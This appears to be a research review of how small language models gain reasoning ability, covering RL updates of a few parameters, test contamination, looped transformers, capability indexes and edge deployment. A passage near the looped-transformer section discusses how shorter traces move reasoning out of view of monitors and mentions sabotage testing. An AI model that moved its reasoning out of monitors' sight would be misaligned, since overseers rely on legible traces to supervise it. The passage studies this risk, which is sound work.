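On average, training 13 parameters produced two thirds of the improvement from training the whole model, and training 196 produced 87%. These shares may be too high. Morris and colleagues took the figures for no training and for full training from SimpleRL-Zoo, an earlier study that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models. If those figures describe the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, part of the apparent improvement from training so few parameters comes from starting with the instruct version, which had already been trained further.

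Smaller models needed more trained parameters. Training 16 parameters gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only 29% of the improvement from full training, and reaching 80% took 252. Meta's Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

### Why imitation needs larger updates

Supervised fine-tuning worked much less well at this scale. It brought the model to 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

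They explain this by how much information the model must absorb under each method. A written solution contains the mathematics, but also wording, order and layout. Supervised training teaches the model to predict every token, without marking which ones matter for getting the answer right. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own solutions, and the only new information is whether each was correct, at most one bit per attempt. Three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts each make 90,000 attempts, so the rewards contain at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. Over many attempts, whatever helps the model succeed is consistently associated with the reward, while the effects of accidental wording cancel out.

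This is a hypothesis, and the experiment tested one kind of supervised training, which used solutions the model had not written itself. Morris and colleagues note that training on the model's own solutions may give different results.

### From 26 bytes to the base model

The argument that the ability was there all along has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training added only 26 bytes, or 208 bits, to the model.
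2. A procedure for solving word problems takes far more than 208 bits to write down.
3. After training, the model solves 91% of the problems.
4. Therefore the procedure was in the model before this training began.

The second premise is hard to doubt, since 26 bytes hold only 26 letters of plain text. A large effect on billions of parameters would not show that the 13 numbers contain much information. A page number can lead a reader to a long passage, but it can be short only because the book already contains the passage.

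The conclusion is also less surprising given that the model solves 76% of school problems without further training. It plainly has a procedure for them, so the remaining question is why it failed on the rest. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed the style of its answers, particularly their length. Writing more steps improves accuracy in mathematics, and changing very few parameters may be enough to make a model prefer longer answers.

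Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already gone through post-training, which may have included many worked solutions, so the reasoning ability it had before this training may not all have come from the base model. The paper's table of harder tests also covers Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba pretrained for mathematics. Training 196 parameters gave it only 29% of the improvement from full training, compared with 87% for the instruct model. On AIME 2024, it reached 40% with full training and 30% with about 100,000 trained parameters, a difference of three problems.

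### Test questions that Qwen2.5 could complete from memory

The model might have memorized the answers instead of learning a procedure. In *Reasoning or Memorization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the first part of a test question and checked whether they could write the rest word for word. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, about 2²⁴ being a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question. The table shows the percentage of questions each model completed exactly when given the first 60%.

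| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly when given only the first 60% of each question's text. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, the figure was 2%. This pattern is hard to explain except by contamination.

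The audit casts doubt on the MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024 rows of the table for harder tests. It does not cover GSM8K, so it neither confirms nor refutes the main result of the 13-parameter experiment. Morris and colleagues do cite the audit's findings as a possible explanation for why Qwen models improve with so few trained parameters.

On Minerva Math, which shows almost no leakage, training 13 parameters produced only 11% of the improvement from full training, compared with about 75% on each of the three leaked tests. So memorisation may well be part of why 13 parameters were enough. But training 196 parameters, still under 400 bytes, produced 88% of the improvement on Minerva Math, where memorised questions could have helped very little. This is a rough check, and with 272 questions in Minerva Math, a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

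Contamination weakens the claim that the base model already had a reasoning procedure. It doesn't weaken the claim that training the thirteen parameters added little, since a memorised answer is, if anything, a clearer example of something the base model already contained.

Wu and colleagues mainly investigated other researchers' reports that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 even when training rewarded random or wrong answers. They reproduced this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Llama 3.1 8B gained little or got worse. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model's accuracy. Correct rewards steadily raised accuracy past what they took to be the base model's ceiling. Gains on AIME 2025 or later tests are therefore much better evidence about a small model built on Qwen2.5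 than gains on MATH-500.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether models trained with reinforcement learning solve any problems that their base models cannot. A base model may solve a problem only rarely, so a single attempt is not enough to tell. They compared each trained model with its base model by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, with k up to the hundreds.

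The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more as the number of attempts grew. The base version of a 32B model solved about 9% more of the Minerva Math problems than the trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but also makes it lose some of the rarer ones.

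With so many attempts, the base model could get some answers right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found a sound argument for five out of six. They found the same pattern on programming problems, where guessing is nearly impossible.

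The usual training method makes this outcome likely. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt counts by how far it is above or below the average of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, the successful ones get an advantage of 1.7 and the failures get −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only 8% of groups of eight attempts include a success. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the lost solutions to problems of this kind, which the base model can solve, but too rarely for training to reinforce the solutions.

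Researchers at Nvidia argued that such limits come from the way developers train. Their ProRL project had trained a 1.5B model with 16 attempts per problem, and its scores levelled off after 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued from that point with 512 attempts per problem, and the scores rose again. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 512 attempts. New problems can have a similar effect. *Golden Goose* (2026) turned web text into more than 700,000 multiple-choice tasks and used them to improve 1.5B and 4B models whose scores had stopped rising.

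Higher scores alone don't settle the dispute, because training could raise them just by making the model more reliable at reaching solutions it could already find. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) generally supports that view, but it cites evidence that a model can outperform its base model after prolonged training, even when many attempts are allowed.

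If reinforcement learning only made likely solutions likelier, the same effect should be possible without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) tried this by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Computing this exactly is impractical, so the method approximates it by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer. Sampled this way, base models roughly matched models trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes beat them.

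Two studies from October 2026 got weaker results. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* found that the method beats simply lowering the temperature only if the base model already suits the task. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the method raised accuracy on MATH-500 by about 3 points, but the trained models were still 8 to 12 points ahead there and 5 to 14 points ahead on AIME problems. The paper also tested a mixture in which the base model wrote most of each answer and the trained model made the choice at a small fraction of positions. The mixture had a similar lead. So training seems to change few decisions, as one might expect from a 26-byte update, but the base model would not have made those decisions by itself.

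### Artificial problems with known training data

For most base models, nobody outside the company that made them knows what was in the training data, so it is hard to tell whether a solution is new to the model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

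Reinforcement learning improved pass@1 on problems within that range but left pass@128 unchanged, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, slightly beyond what the model had seen, raised pass@128 on the harder problems by up to 42 points. Training on problems far beyond its reach did not help. The model also needed some earlier exposure to a problem's setting, such as a school or a zoo. Reinforcement learning could build on simple examples from a new setting if they made up 1% of the pretraining data, but 0.1% was too little.

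In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a pretrained model solved none of the problems on the two hardest levels of an artificial task, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems within 16 attempts. During training, the model first became more reliable at the elementary steps and then combined them into shorter procedures. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise argues that a base model may have all the parts of a solution without ever putting them together.

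Training a model on separate skills may not teach it to combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct often improved at single skills when trained on them, but the gains did not reliably carry over to tasks that combined those skills. Training on the combined tasks substantially improved performance on them and mostly preserved or improved the single skills.

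The two sides have thus largely studied different problems. Pretraining data contains a lot of school and competition mathematics, so on those problems reinforcement learning mainly makes the model more reliable. When a model knows the individual steps but has seldom seen them combined, reinforcement learning can help it solve problems it could not solve before. The evidence for this effect comes mostly from very small models and artificial tasks, so its importance for a 3B or 8B model in ordinary use is still uncertain.

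### What small models take from large ones

Distillation trains a model on solutions that it did not have to find itself. Yue and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B: the base model, one that another team trained with reinforcement learning, and one that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning traces from its large model R1. The distilled version stayed well above the base model at every number of attempts, so it could solve problems that the base model could not. Since the trained versions came from different teams with different data, the comparison doesn't show how much distillation would outperform reinforcement learning with equal resources.

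This fits the difference in update size Morris and colleagues found. Imitating a teacher requires a larger update because each solution contains so much information. Some of that information is only style, but some may be a method the small model lacked.

Fine-tuning on a small number of a teacher's solutions can help a model solve more problems. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first gave each model 256 attempts per problem to find those it could rarely or never solve. They picked 20 of these, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. They went through this cycle three times. Average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement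 learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method also selects training problems by difficulty, which may account for some of the gain.

### Layers and written steps

A model that has learned a procedure may still be unable to carry it out in a single pass through its layers. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained very small models from scratch on deduction problems with facts and if-then rules, similar to those in PROLONG. The models learned both to answer directly and to write out the deduction before answering.

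When a model answers directly, its number of layers limits how many steps it can take. Suppose A is a fact and the rules are "if A then B" and "if A and B then C". The first layer can derive B, but C needs a second layer because it depends on B. In simple chains, the model can take a shortcut by combining rules. From "if A then B", "if B then C", "if C then D" and "if D then E", one layer can derive "if A then C" and "if C then E", and the next can derive "if A then E", so four steps take two layers. When rules have several conditions, the number of possible combinations soon becomes too large for this shortcut.

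The table shows accuracy on direct answers for proofs of depth 5, where guessing would score 50%.

| Layers | One condition per rule | Three conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 60% |
| 4 | 92% | 65% |
| 8 | 98% | 90% |

Widening the layers of the eight-layer models added parameters but made no significant difference. Applying a single layer eight times, as a looped model does, worked about as well as, or better than, using eight separate layers. With up to 128 layers, direct answers became as accurate as written deductions on problems up to depth 6, the greatest depth in the training data. On deeper problems, the models still did better when they wrote out the steps.

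Layer count does not follow directly from parameter count. VibeThinker-3B has 36 layers, more than Qwen2.5-7B. But no practical model has enough layers for a long proof, so large models need written steps too. Vompa and Tammet also tested open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters. On one type of problem, the models' direct answers were no better than guessing from depth 2 onwards, but Qwen3-30B stayed above 90% when it wrote a trace. A small model that writes a trace can therefore beat a much larger one that has to answer at once.

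Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning traces also help models remember facts, even for simple questions with nothing to work out. On one set of factual questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was 20.6% without a trace and 26.2% when they replaced its trace with "Let me think." repeated many times. The extra tokens apparently give the model more computation to find the fact. Real traces helped more, because the model often recalled related facts that led it to the answer. If those facts were false, the answer was more likely to be false too.

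### Reflection in small models

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with words such as "wait" or "hmm" and go back over their work. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in eight Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They took about 13,400 points where a model had written such a word. From each point, they let the model continue eight times with the word and eight times with all such words forbidden, and compared how often it reached the right answer.

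The small models reflected about as readily as the larger ones but gained less from it. Reflection mostly helped when some continuations already reached the right answer, by making that answer more frequent. When none did, prompting the model to check its work did little. A relevant hint from a stronger model helped much more, though it did not give away the answer.

Lee and colleagues call the first situation an execution bottleneck and the second a knowledge bottleneck. These names are somewhat too definite, because a model with a 5% chance of success from some point will fail in all eight continuations about two times in three. Some apparent gaps in knowledge may therefore be problems that the model can solve but rarely does. Still, knowledge bottlenecks were much more common in science than in mathematics, as one would expect if the distinction is real.

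Small models also made less use of the information they received. Giving a small reasoning model a search engine may therefore not make up for what it does not know, because it could find the right fact and still fail to use it in its solution.

Training can improve this. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to reason first and ask stronger models questions when it got stuck. On 1,158 hard problems, its pass@8 rose from 21.2% to 46.0%, above the 41.6% of Qwen3-14B working alone. The stronger models saw only the questions, not the original problem, and the system rejected questions that copied too much of the problem's wording. This rule was meant to stop the small model from handing over the whole task, and it does not keep sensitive details out of the questions. An organisation that needs to keep its text in-house would therefore have to run the stronger models on its own hardware too.

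## Small models on a broad capability index: MiniCPM5 and Inkling 2 Mini

The sparse model MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B scored 123 of 126 points in a test of AI models on the 2026 Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, according to a promotional article from Sina, *刚刚，面壁智能开源端侧新王炸！2.5B 的速度，IMO & CMO 金牌的脑子* (2026). The same week, Artificial Analysis gave it 11 out of 100 on its Intelligence Index, where the leading closed models score about 60.

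The two results are compatible because the index contains very little that resembles an olympiad problem. More than half of it consists of long tasks that a model carries out on a computer, and another fifth tests factual recall.

### What the index combines

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index in October. It is a weighted average of nine tests.

| Test | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
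| AA-Briefcase | Write reports and other files for business projects with thousands of source files | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Complete office workflows across several simulated business apps | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of a real open-source project well enough for its maintainers to accept | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks at a computer's command line | 10% |
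| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research workflows at the command line | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems, with Python available | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, or decline to | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer 500 hard reasoning questions and 500 hard knowledge questions | 10% |

In five of these tests, which make up 60% of the index, the model works as an agent. It runs commands or calls other programs, reads the results and decides what to do next. AA-Briefcase allows up to 500 such turns per task. If HLE-Diamond counts half as reasoning and half as knowledge, knowledge questions make up 20% of the index and hard reasoning questions 15%. None of the tests is like the Prolog proofs or zebra puzzles on which small models did fairly well.

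Agent tasks tend to magnify small differences in reliability. In FrontierCode, a solution that fails any essential check scores zero, and a Terminal-Bench-Science task counts only if it passes every test. Errors also add up over many steps, as they do in long proofs. If one mistake ruins a 50-step task, a model that gets 99% of steps right completes 61% of such tasks, and one that gets 96% right completes 13%. The effect is weaker in practice because real agents can correct some of their mistakes.

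The scale also has some quirks, described in Artificial Analysis's methodology. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, as in chess, which the index converts to a share with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000, so the best rating in October, 1,812, counted as only 66%. The index also gives 5% of its weight to declining factual questions that a model would get wrong. A model that declined every question would earn 5 points, nearly half of MiniCPM5's total.

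### Scores of small and closed models

The table shows scores on version 5 from October to December 2026, mostly at the highest effort setting each model offers. Inkling 2 Mini's active parameter count includes repeated uses of the same parameters.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (closed) | undisclosed | undisclosed | about 62 |
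| Gemini 4 Carbon (closed) | undisclosed | undisclosed | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | undisclosed | undisclosed | 59 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (closed) | undisclosed | undisclosed | 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna (closed) | undisclosed | undisclosed | 28 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 | 5.4 | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 27 | 20 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA | 36 | 4 | 14 |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15 | 2.77 | 11 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 | 30 | 6 |

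Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks above all of these, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The best small model in the table scores about a third as high as the leaders.

Size alone does not explain how the open-weight models rank. Meta's Muse Glimmer uses about eleven times as many parameters per token as MiniCPM5 but scores lower. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, matches Qwen3.8-27B's score with a fifth as many parameters per token.

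The cheaper closed models also score higher. GPT-6 Luna scores 28 at $0.15 per task, while Inkling 2 Mini costs $0.59 per task through its developer's own service, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). An organisation that can send its text to an outside service would get a better score for less money from Luna. Luna's size is undisclosed, so its lead may come from its parameter count or its training.

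The amount of computation a model uses while answering also makes a large difference. When version 5 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, with the same parameters. But even the lower score is 15 points above Inkling 2 Mini's.

### Reasoning, recall and agent tasks

Models with the same total can score differently on the index's components. In April 2026, on an earlier version of the index, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-5 at medium effort both scored 42. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B, the open-weight model, was ahead on agent tasks, with 55 points against 46. On AA-Omniscience, which adds points for correct answers and subtracts them for wrong ones, Qwen3.5-27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. Google's Gemma 4 31B compared similarly with GPT-5 at low effort.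 It was ahead on command-line tasks and on Humanity's Last Exam, the predecessor of HLE-Diamond, but far behind on AA-Omniscience.

This suggests that a model of about 30 billion parameters can catch up with an older closed model on agent tasks well before it catches up on knowledge. But GPT-5 was eight months old by then, so the comparison does not show that small models do well on agent tasks relative to current closed models.

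AA-Omniscience scores have since become harder to interpret. MiniCPM5 scores −2 and Qwen3.8-27B −6, while Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48. Artificial Analysis calls knowledge a relative strength of MiniCPM5. But Qwen3.8-27B scores 36 points higher than Qwen3.5-27B, which is the same size, even though a revision of the questions in between lowered scores by 2 points on average. Li found that newer models recall no more rare facts than older ones of the same size, so Qwen3.8-27B is unlikely to know that much more than its predecessor. It probably declines to answer more often when it is unsure.

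Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives an example of this in Inkling 2 Small, a much larger relative of Inkling 2 Mini. Compared with its predecessor, Inkling Small, the model raised the share of questions it answered correctly only from 32% to 34%, but the share it attempted fell from 77% to 53%, and it gave far fewer wrong answers. Declining to answer when unsure is useful, but it is a different ability from knowing the answer. MiniCPM5's −2 may therefore be due more to caution than to the facts it has stored.

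The two small models have few published component scores. The closest substitute is Inkling 2 Small, because Thinking Machines describes Inkling 2 Mini's strengths as similar. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) lists 594 billion parameters for the model, 17 billion of them active. Inkling 2 Small scores 31 on the index, and the table compares it with the best result on each test when version 5 came out.

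| Test | Best model | Best score | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | Gemini 4 Argon | 78% | 46% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% | 25% |
| HLE-Diamond | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 29% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67% | 13% |

It reaches more than half of the best score on office workflows and on code changes, but only a fifth on command-line tasks. The differences among agent tasks are larger than the difference between agent tasks as a group and HLE-Diamond, so calling it good at reasoning and bad at agent work would be too simple.

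Recall is also a weakness of the leading closed models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each answered 78% of HLE-Diamond's reasoning questions correctly, but only 58% and 50% of its knowledge questions. Scoring MiniCPM5 separately on the two types of question would show directly whether its olympiad result carries over to hard reasoning questions in other subjects.

### The same model on two versions of the index

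Qwen3.8-27B looked far stronger in August 2026, when it scored 52 on the version of the index then in use, one point behind two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1,700 billion parameters. Willison (2026) called it "truly astonishing". Claude Opus 5 led at the time with 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On version 5, Qwen3.8-27B scores 20, 38 points below the model that led when that version came out.

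The tests in the index changed more than the models did. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions on which VibeThinker-3B scored 70.2%, because the leading models were already scoring near its maximum. Version 5 then added harder agent tasks and raised the share of the index with private questions or answers to 60%.

If developers tuned small models to public tests, private tests would widen the gap. Harder tests would widen it even without tuning. Results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, suggest that difficulty matters at least as much. It trails the leaders most on HLE-Diamond (37% against 68%) and Terminal-Bench-Science (34% against 63%), which are both public. But Kimi is very large, and the causes may differ for small models.

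### Running the same layers three times

Inkling 2 Mini has an unusual design called a looped transformer. In an ordinary language model, each token passes through every layer once. If *A* stands for the first layers, *B* for the middle ones and *C* for the last, then

output = *C*(*B*(*A*(input)))

and in Inkling 2 Mini, where the middle layers run three times,

output = *C*(*B*(*B*(*B*(*A*(input)))))

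Twelve of the model's 24 layers belong to *B*, so each token goes through 12 + 3 × 12 = 48 layers of computation, but only 24 layers are stored. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* describes a variant that repeats the whole stack of layers and learns how many rounds to use.

Repeated passes can help with reasoning because each pass can build on the results of the one before, as in Vompa and Tammet's very small looped models.

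A looped model needs no extra memory for parameters, but it takes longer to generate each token. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) lists 3.4 billion active parameters, or 5.4 billion counting repeats (Artificial Analysis puts the first number at 3.1 billion). The two extra passes account for the 2 billion difference, so the looped layers must have about 1 billion active parameters. The model's speed depends on the larger number because the processor has to fetch these parameters again on every pass.

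A sparse design therefore uses more memory to save time per token, and looping does the reverse. Inkling 2 Mini uses both. It stores most of its parameters in 4 bits each and occupies about 20 GB, which is too much for a phone but not for a well-equipped laptop. Thinking Machines' researchers ran it offline during a flight, on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory, and had it program a playable flight simulator.

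### What additional passes improve

Inkling 2 Mini's index score can't show whether looping helps. Raschka (2026) cautions that training data, later training and effort settings affect such scores, as well as a model's design. A controlled test would have to change only the number of passes.

Thinking Machines did this with a research model that can run with different numbers of passes. The developers measured how well it solves problems without writing a reasoning trace, using a time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would need for the hardest problems the model can usually solve. The time horizon rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. On a test of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, scores kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as in training.

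More passes also helped on tests with very long inputs, including one that requires tracing connections through a large network. They did not help on AA-Omniscience or three other tests of knowledge. Because the parameters were the same in every condition, this is direct evidence that more computation can improve reasoning without improving recall. It agrees with the view of Li and VibeThinker-3B's developers that facts need parameters in a way that reasoning procedures do not.

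The evidence comes from the company that sells the model, and it compares a single looped model with itself. A model that learned to use several passes may do worse with one pass than an ordinary model would, which would exaggerate the benefit of looping. Showing that looping is a better use of a training budget would require a comparison with an ordinary model trained on the same data with the same amount of computation.

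The research model's reasoning traces became shorter with more passes. Thinking Machines presents this as an advantage, since a model that reasons more per token should need fewer tokens. However, Artificial Analysis found that Inkling 2 Mini generated about 38% more tokens per task than Qwen3.8-27B for the same index score, while using much less computation in total.

Shorter traces may also make a model harder to supervise, because people and monitoring programs often rely on the trace to see what it is doing. Thinking Machines reports that the traces stayed legible at every number of passes, and that the model did not become more prone to sabotage in agent tasks as the passes increased. These results are reassuring for up to a few passes, but looping still moves part of the reasoning out of the trace, so nobody can read that part.

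Thinking Machines relies on search to supply knowledge the model lacks. Inkling 2 Mini leads open-weight models of similar size on BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, two tests of finding information online. This lends some support to combining a small reasoning model with a search engine, an idea that users of VibeThinker-3B also raised. Search ability adds little to a model's score on the index, because models have to answer AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond without tools. A hospital or ministry that keeps its text in-house might also be unable to use web search, and would then need a local collection of documents.

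### Six to twelve months behind

Another way to express the gap is as a lag, which is how long ago the best closed model had the score that a given open-weight model has now. Estimates differ depending on whether they cover only models that fit on consumer hardware or open-weight models of any size.

In 2025, the research group Epoch AI made the best-known estimate of how far models on consumer hardware lag. It looked at the strongest open-weight models that could run on a single gaming graphics card, then Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) puts their lag at a year or less on GPQA, MMLU, LMArena (a ranking based on users' preferences) and an early version of the Artificial Analysis index. The original note, which Longterm Wiki preserves, gives 6 to 12 months. The estimate includes models with up to 40 billion parameters,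 several times the size of a model that fits on a phone.

Epoch AI added that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The fall in Qwen3.8-27B's score on the newer index is consistent with such optimisation, although harder tests could also have caused it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far the best open-weight models of any size lag behind closed ones. It used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale even though they took different tests. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its parameters came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until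 a better open-weight model appears. Raschka counts only public releases, so companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

These numbers do not apply to models that an organisation could run on a laptop, but the same scale gives a rough lower limit on how far smaller models lag behind closed ones. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* lists Nanbeige4.3-33B at 306 and Qwen3.8-27B at 303, the two highest scores in that range. Both are below Ergo's 323, which a closed model had reached by 9 June, so both were at least 177 days behind in early December. Inkling 2 Mini matched them on the Intelligence Index, so its lag is probably similar. K2 Horizon 7B, the highest-scoring model on that list with fewer than 10 billion parameters in total, scored 263, so its lag must be at least as long and is probably much longer.

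A lag of at least six months is consistent with Epoch AI's range from 2025. But six months is only a minimum, so it doesn't show whether small models have kept pace since then or fallen further behind.

### Why a short lag can mean a large gap

A model can be only months behind and still score far below the leaders, because the gap depends on how fast the leaders improve:

gap ≈ points gained by the leaders per year × lag in years

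The top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning traces improved by 6 points a year. A nine-month lag means a gap of 10.5 points at 14 points a year, but only 4.5 at 6 points a year.

The Progress Index shows the same effect. The best closed score rose by up to 45 points between 9 June and 3 December, from at least 323 to 368. That is about the same as the 43-point gap between Nanbeige4.3-33B, the best listed model for a powerful desktop computer, and K2 Horizon 7B, the best listed model under 10 billion parameters.

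Whether the lag or the gap matters more depends on the task. Sorting incoming letters by subject does not get harder from year to year, so once a small model does it well enough, its gap to the best models no longer matters. The gap does matter for finding security flaws before an attacker does, because the attacker may be using the best model available.

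## Sensor diagnosis: when a local model is faster than a cloud model

In *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing*, Varol, Kołodziej and colleagues (2026) had five small models on a laptop and five closed models in the cloud check whether the air in an office was within safe limits. The best small models came within two percentage points of the best closed ones. When the answer was a single word, the local models were faster, averaging 0.22 seconds compared with 1.4 seconds for the cloud models. When the models had to write out their reasoning first, the local models were slower, taking 3.7 seconds compared with 2.5 in the cloud.

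The small models reached this accuracy only after an ordinary program had compared the sensor readings with their limits. The laptop is faster only for outputs of up to a few dozen tokens, and current reasoning models often write tens of thousands.

### Yes-or-no questions about air

The indoor readings come from sensors in a hallway, a kitchen and an office at Tampere University in Finland, and the outdoor readings come from 2023 records for Helsinki, Katowice and Warsaw. For each place, Varol and colleagues paired readings from 20 points in time with 240 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the air is good enough to work in. A third of the questions are about air quality, a third about temperature and humidity, and a third about both. A program worked out the correct answers from fixed limits.

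The laptop had a graphics card with 6 GB of memory. Its five models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and included Microsoft's phi4-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The cloud models were three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini Flash models. Each model answered every question with three kinds of input:

- Raw readings: a list of limits and measured values, for example an upper limit of 120 for ozone and a reading of 150.
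- Comparisons: a sentence for each reading, written by a program, which would state that ozone is 150 and exceeds the upper limit by 25%.
- Comparisons and status: the same sentences plus a summary line for comfort and one for air quality, such as "Air quality safety status: unsafe (one or more pollutant limits exceeded)".

The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Models | Answer | Raw readings | Comparisons | Comparisons and status |
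|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, indoor | direct | 50.9 | 71.5 | 81.7 |
| Local, indoor | with reasoning | 57.0 | 67.9 | 78.8 |
| Local, outdoor | direct | 63.7 | 80.4 | 89.3 |
| Local, outdoor | with reasoning | 62.8 | 80.2 | 86.8 |
| Cloud, indoor | direct | 74.5 | 74.3 | 88.6 |
| Cloud, indoor | with reasoning | 62.0 | 62.9 | 76.6 |
| Cloud, outdoor | direct | 90.3 | 89.7 | 94.8 |
| Cloud, outdoor | with reasoning | 92.0 | 88.9 | 95.4 |

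Individual models differed a great deal. The next table is for direct answers with comparisons and status.

| Model | Indoor accuracy | Outdoor accuracy | Seconds per answer, outdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini (local) | 97.4% | 92.9% | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (local) | 77.9% | 96.8% | 0.31 |
| Ministral 3 3B (local) | 58.1% | 67.8% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 95.6% | 3.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.3% | 98.1% | 1.96 |
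| GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 97.4% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 95.8% | 94.4% | 0.63 |

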